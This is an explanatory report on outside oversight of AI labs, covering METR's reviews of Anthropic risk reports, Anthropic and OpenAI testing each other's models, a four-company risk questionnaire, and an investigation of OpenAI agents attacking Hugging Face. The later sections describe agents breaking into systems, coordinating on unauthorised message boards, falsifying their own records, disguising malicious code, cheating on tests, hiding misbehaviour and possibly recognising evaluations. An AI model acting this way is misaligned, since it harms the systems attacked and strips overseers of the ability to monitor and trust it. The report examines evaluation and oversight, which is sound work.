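METR classed the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right. The sample size was a real weakness, since even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random and all of them had answered no, up to about 17% of its staff might have said yes (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). But a bigger survey with the same answer options would have helped very little, because even if 1,000 employees had all chosen "<50%", the risk could still have been anywhere from 0% to 50%. METR recommended a larger sample anyway, along with a better description of how long participants had used the model and with what access.

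METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well. It had learned from its own randomised trials of software developers' productivity that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. The survey required a harder judgment, a forecast of how good the model would become with better tools, from people who may not have spent much time using it.

The survey's framing may have biased the answers downwards. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a safety level at which its policy called for stricter precautions. At the start, Anthropic told staff that their responses were one of its main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought employees might infer the expected answer and asked for neutral wording, but again treated the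 issue as minor.

Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant. The company reported that they either had been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it noted that people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

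Anthropic followed up with people whose answers implied higher risk, and that selection may be more of a problem than the pressure. If two of the other 11 had made the opposite mistake and pictured a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. Checking for errors only in the answers that implied higher risk will shift the result towards lower risk, even if every conversation is friendly.

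METR had two objections unrelated to the survey. First, Anthropic had assumed without argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research, though METR thought this was probably correct. Second, Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same risks, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction. An employee at a company where this was beginning to happen could still truthfully answer that Opus 4.6 was no substitute for a researcher.

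METR wrote two versions of the review. The original assessed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue in the original review. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements but the report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

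METR removed both points from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix them. It kept its verdict and all its objections to the argument itself. METR recommends reading the original review. This makes sense, because someone who saw only the update would read that METR had no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and might miss that Anthropic had miscounted one of 16 answers in its main piece of evidence.

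METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would then have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the issues as critical.

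Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove confidential material but not block a review.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October and the section on automated research on 5 November.

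According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the research section that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe it was working twice as fast as it would without AI. METR reviewed this section using the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

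METR published a second, longer document on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff had studied Anthropic's internal data, with access that METR called unprecedented, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.) METR's central estimate was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate, and thought the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also limited the estimate to well-specified tasks, since most benchmarks use work that a computer can mark.

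### How METR reached its estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It is Anthropic's version of a measure by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR compared how quickly AECI scores for Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models made a large difference to this result. METR had scores for three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and was using internally. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace. That explanation no longer works once the internal models are included, which an outside reader of system cards could not have discovered.

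The range from 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects the judgement of METR's staff about all the evidence, and they did not entirely agree. They drew on about 15 interviews with key employees, internal surveys, records of computing use, and data on improvements in training methods. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though this figure came from informal polls and interviews.

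A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would be only about twice as fast. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR had warned in May. METR described the self-reports as consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret, and didn't base the estimate on them alone.

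METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

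METR listed several reasons its estimate might be too high. Progress on messy work may be slower than progress on benchmarks. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. METR might have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects.

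### How far Anthropic and METR disagree

Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" and METR's "about twice as fast" are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the current pace of progress with the past pace, whatever the cause of the change. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8, which is not yet twice as fast. But Anthropic was already using AI during the earlier period, so the speedup compared with having no AI at all would be more than 1.8 times.

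Timing also matters, because Anthropic's report covered the period to July and METR's estimate was for October. Anthropic's own estimates were rising too, and according to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. None of this fully excuses the August report, because METR reviewed it on its own terms and still found that it understated the acceleration.

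The difference matters because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on METR's findings and the wording of the company's policy. An estimated speedup factor that could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether she is right, and probably no measurement available today could. Anthropic would do better to have the precautions ready well before its best estimate reaches 2.

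The findings also support the objection METR made in May. Its staff understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, so by the standard of the February survey there was arguably still little to worry about. But the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because people were working with AI rather than being replaced by it.

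Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

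### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and some of them did.

| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | What Anthropic redacted |
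|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | The AECI comparison and its confidence interval | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| AI is responsible for most of the speed-up | Some of the evidence, including what staff reported about their own productivity | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure |
| METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months | The conclusion, and an admission that METR's view changed several times | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |

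McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they were made because the material was commercially sensitive and because explaining what was driving the speed-up could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is a good one if METR is right about the danger, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material each reason covers.

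In the 2025 pilot review, METR could look at what Anthropic had removed and assure the public that little of it mattered, but it could not give that assurance this time. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so another group of experts with the same documents might have reached a noticeably different estimate.

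### Who asks for a review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time. The 2025 pilot was a voluntary rehearsal, and Anthropic invited METR to carry out the investigation that ended in November 2026. In practice, the company has chosen its reviewer, within its policy's limits on reviewers' financial interests.

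METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its verdicts in May and November were not lenient. The bigger problem with inviting only one reviewer is that it may leave parts of a report unreviewed. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report, and said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI would automate research in such fields later than it automates AI research. The trust could use its power to request reviews to send those sections to specialists, without waiting for Anthropic to choose the topic.

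### What a reviewer can catch

Reviewers of a written argument are good at finding conclusions that go beyond the evidence. METR could see that "below 50%" does not mean "very unlikely" without computing power or a special test, but it had to see the survey behind the argument. Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold no longer looked like strong evidence once METR learned how the company had worded the question, what the lowest answer was and how it had counted the missing response.

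A reviewer can also prompt a company to check its own facts. Anthropic corrected its account of the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought because METR asked a precise question and then asked for the details. This depended on Anthropic being willing to look and having records to check.

A reviewer who works from documents is much less likely to find a fault that the company has not noticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that help prevent misuse. According to ai.rud.is, the gap led Anthropic to retroactively raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An expert who read an earlier description of the filters could have found the argument entirely sound. Someone would have had to test the filters or inspect the system that ran them to discover the gap.

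Deception by the model poses a similar problem. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, both the developer and the reviewer will see reassuring results. METR could explain why this was possible for Opus 4 and recommend experiments to measure it, but could not rule it out by reading more carefully.

Reviews also take time. METR published its verdict on the August report's research section 83 days after the report came out, and its verdict on the February section after more than two months. By the second review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and METR agreed that the risk was very low partly because there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research, which was one of its main reasons. Anthropic could not have used that evidence to decide whether to release the model, because it came from the release. Anthropic also had a more capable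 model by then, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February section nor METR's review of it covered.

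## What has been learned from comparing companies and investigating an incident?

A reviewer of a single risk report works mainly from evidence that the company gathered, and has little to compare it with. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and in 2026 METR put the same questions to four companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI let outsiders examine the records to work out what its models had been doing.

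### Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on models the other was already selling. They exchanged results in advance to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, then published on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported on its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models to let the other's tests run, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or the Claude app.

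Anthropic wanted to know what harmful things a model might try if it had the chance. It mainly used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that generated scenarios, played the user and held long conversations with each model. Claude also scored the conversations for behaviour such as helping with crimes, *sycophancy* (flattering users or endorsing their delusions) and leaking an organisation's secrets to the press. A separate test measured whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

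OpenAI tested whether models kept following the instructions of the business deploying them when a user tried to override those instructions. It also tested whether users could *jailbreak* the models (trick them into giving forbidden answers), how often the models made up facts, and whether they *schemed* (deceived people in pursuit of some goal). Several of these tests gave every model the same fixed prompts, whereas Anthropic's auditor adapted as the conversation went on.

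Anthropic's auditor ran Claude with extended reasoning off, while OpenAI mostly left it on. This difference matters because OpenAI found that Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning than without it.

A bigger difficulty was that each company had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic's software made models request tools in ordinary text, a format designed for Claude, instead of through the mechanism OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, most often by announcing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn without using it. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software didn't support that model well. In the test of covert side tasks, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to differences in how capable the models were when run in their software,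 which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

OpenAI had a similar problem. Its human testers had found many of the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, so the prompts could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Its automatic grader for jailbreaks also made mistakes. On a test of 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap.

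In one prompt, a landlord who despised families with babies, old people and disabled people asked for something professional and lawful to say to them. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader marked this as a pass. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same criteria of credit, income and references. The grader marked this as a failure, though it is arguably the better answer. OpenAI found that such grading errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models.

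Neither company claimed that its figures supported a precise ranking, but some of the broad findings are believable. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, a finding that is more credible because it favoured a competitor. They also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI replied that this broadly matched its own research priorities. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the results covered models it was already replacing.

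The exchange covered the companies' models but not their decisions, so it did not show testers how a rival sets its thresholds or whether its staff disagreed about a release. It did lead both companies to publish a good deal about their own tests, including flaws that are easier to notice on an unfamiliar model. This may have been the most useful result for process transparency.

OpenAI concluded that more standard testing software would make future exchanges easier, and that independent evaluators such as the government institutes could help. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires skill with another developer's models. They thought publishing the test materials, so that anyone could run the tests, would often be more practical.

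### The same questions for four companies

METR began by asking OpenAI to answer an *assurance checklist* when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. An outside tester cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether the model was trying its best or whether its written reasoning reflects what it is doing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

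Lucas Sato of METR said the public report left out some details of the checklist and its specific language, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. That may be so, but they left readers with less information for judging the checklist answers. The value of an answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, as it did in Anthropic's staff survey.

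METR used a similar checklist in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a questionnaire and an assessment period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

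METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes in more detail what the companies told it. They described the design of their models, and METR concluded from this that none of the most capable ones could carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. They said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. They also described their monitoring and privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

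METR could check some of this itself. It ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. On questions about training, it probably had to rely much more on what the companies told it. It looked at what agents had done in real use and in its own tests, and documented 44 incidents. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. The evidence Anthropic and OpenAI had exchanged the year before was mostly of these two kinds.

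METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR left out the rest and released a single public report on 19 May. The companies saw a draft a week beforehand but had no right to approve it. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits to correct details or add information.

METR told readers about redactions in a summary statement at the top of the report. It promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and admitted that this was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text, so a reader who would have weighed the evidence differently cannot tell what else is missing.

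The companies could also leave the pilot silently until they approved the use of their information. Outsiders know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't know whether any others started and dropped out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced this design and some of its later choices. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and in some cases it held back an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

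METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, even though it asked them all the same questions. Suppose three companies monitored 90% of their internal agents' work and the fourth monitored 30%. METR would see the difference and could press the fourth company about it in private, but the public might learn only that coverage varied. METR's summary describes the monitoring systems as being of "variable quality" without ranking the companies, so the worst performer is under little public pressure to catch up.

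METR published a conclusion about several companies at once. It judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. A review of one company could not support that conclusion. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The assessment also covered a period of time rather than a product launch, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

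Repeating the questions is useful even with one company, because an assessor can see which answers have changed. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the questionnaire. The terms were stricter than for METR's report on four companies, published 38 days earlier, which none of the companies could veto. This time METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

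### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published guidance on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the guidance.

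Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it. METR thought that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

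OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had seven questions to answer, six of which closely resembled questions in the guidance. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That question is reasonable, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

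| What METR's guidance asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because causes in training were out of scope |
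| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the model in similar situations to see whether it would do worse.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Related behaviour during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, were out of scope. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about the agents but very little about how well the company had handled them.

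### Six days and a thousand transcripts

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They wrote a report and raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August. They published on 26 August.

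On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is good for studying the attack but can give a misleading picture of what else the agents were doing. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board where the agents coordinated. The investigators already had some of these. The new ones changed their understanding of even basic facts. They had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

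To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small sections, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of that activity. This was a good check, and it required a separate record of the messages.

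The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Some agents had also tampered with their own records, a possibility that investigators of ordinary software failures can usually ignore. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

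Nobody could have read all this material in six days. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, which is probably an underestimate, they would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to analyze the data with GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and checked what they could by hand.

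These analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

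The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst is an even more awkward problem, because it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them about the other agents, but they were not confident they would have caught it. A second model from a different company would have been a useful check, at least on a sample, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read confidential transcripts.

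OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI also removed some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used. A person familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Information about how a model was trained is one example.

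OpenAI commented on more than confidential material, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They wrote that concern that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. There is no reason to doubt them, but tone and emphasis affect how alarmed readers are, and readers cannot see which passages changed. Publishing a list of the changes OpenAI requested, with confidential details removed, would help.

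### What each design can show

Tests by a rival would do little to show a regulator whether a developer would notice if its agents began working together against instructions, because the rival has access to the model but not to the developer's monitoring system. Such tests are better for finding bad behaviour that the developer's own tests miss. They also depend less on the developer's goodwill, since anyone who can pay for access to a public model can run many of them.

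A common questionnaire covers monitoring directly, and an assessor with four sets of answers can tell which company's monitoring is behind the others'. Its main weakness is that companies can report only what they have noticed. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A company answering during that week could have honestly given a badly wrong answer.

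An investigation can establish what agents did in much more detail, including things the company had not understood. But it covers one incident at one company, usually after the damage is done, and doesn't show how often similar incidents happen elsewhere. It also can't begin until somebody discovers the incident. If companies could choose which incidents to open to outsiders, the public record would probably over-represent those that were already too visible to hide.

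Investigators can also use their findings to check a company's earlier answers. OpenAI updated its answers to METR's questionnaire for an evaluation published on 26 June, less than two weeks before the incident began. Several OpenAI researchers later told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR could check whether OpenAI mentioned this in its June answers. If it did not, METR would want to know whether OpenAI had missed the behaviour, left it out, or never been asked about it.

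## What may evaluators working inside a company see and publish?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and, as is usual for such testing, OpenAI had to approve the post METR published. METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would look only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

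OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. Until a model was released, its outputs and any work an evaluator had done with it were confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, so evaluators could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives a company more power than it might seem to, because a company and its critic may disagree about the facts.

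METR also had a technical reason for wanting to work inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same software, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found these reports partly reassuring because they meant OpenAI could detect such behaviour. If a later model appeared to behave much better, it might have really improved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that testing before release could not settle which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

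### Two pledges and a negotiation

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic, a French technology site. He said they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

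The terms discussed in private were less generous. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to be frank with an evaluator if a colleague sits in on the conversation. A ban on evaluators working at more than one company would protect secrets, but it would also prevent comparisons like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which compared monitoring at four companies that all gave METR access.

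Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

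The evaluators had already published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

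A company can retaliate against an evaluator by not inviting them back, without suing or even complaining. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

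OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal's sources said they had given it to an outside AI safety organisation. In a 9 October statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

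The researchers disputed OpenAI's account in a letter to its board and safety committees. They said they had acted within their duties, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they believe OpenAI dismissed them for safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext. In the letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations.

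OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees now have reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. The three also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a reasonable request even if the dismissals were justified.

### METR and others at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. Clubic reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

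METR's team cannot see customer data, communications protected by legal privilege or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. To limit leaks further, the team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers collaborating with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

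Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes. It can only require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive, without revealing what they cover. This is a change from earlier practice. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

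METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Anthropic starts newer partners on lower tiers while it checks whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the Virology Capabilities Test, is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. This is useful because METR did not review the equivalent sections of the February report. But evaluators on the lowest tier can publish only with Anthropic's consent, so Anthropic could block a critical review.

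| Terms at Anthropic | Top tier: METR | Middle tier | Lowest tier: SecureBio | Accenture and its AI business, Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | – | One review, of a single chapter | A first phase; investment planned over five years |
| Systems and documents | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with listed exceptions | More than the lowest tier | Whatever Anthropic provides for a specific inquiry | Not settled at the announcement in September |
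| Contact with staff | Staff encouraged to treat them as colleagues | Less than an employee would have | As Anthropic allows | Not settled in September |
| Publication and redaction | No veto; redactions only in narrow, agreed categories | No veto; same redactions | Only with Anthropic's consent | Anthropic says it approves reports by new evaluators |
| Describing limits | May say that redactions were excessive | – | – | – |
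| Payment and conflicts | No payment; free access to models | No stake in Anthropic or financial dependence on it | Same rule as the middle tier | Anthropic pays; the companies also run a joint business group |

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that differ a great deal from one another. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

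| Terms at OpenAI | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people for four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Systems and documents | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | The internal workings of models, studied with Goodfire's own software |
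| Contact with staff | People OpenAI has approved | As agreed with OpenAI | People OpenAI has approved | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
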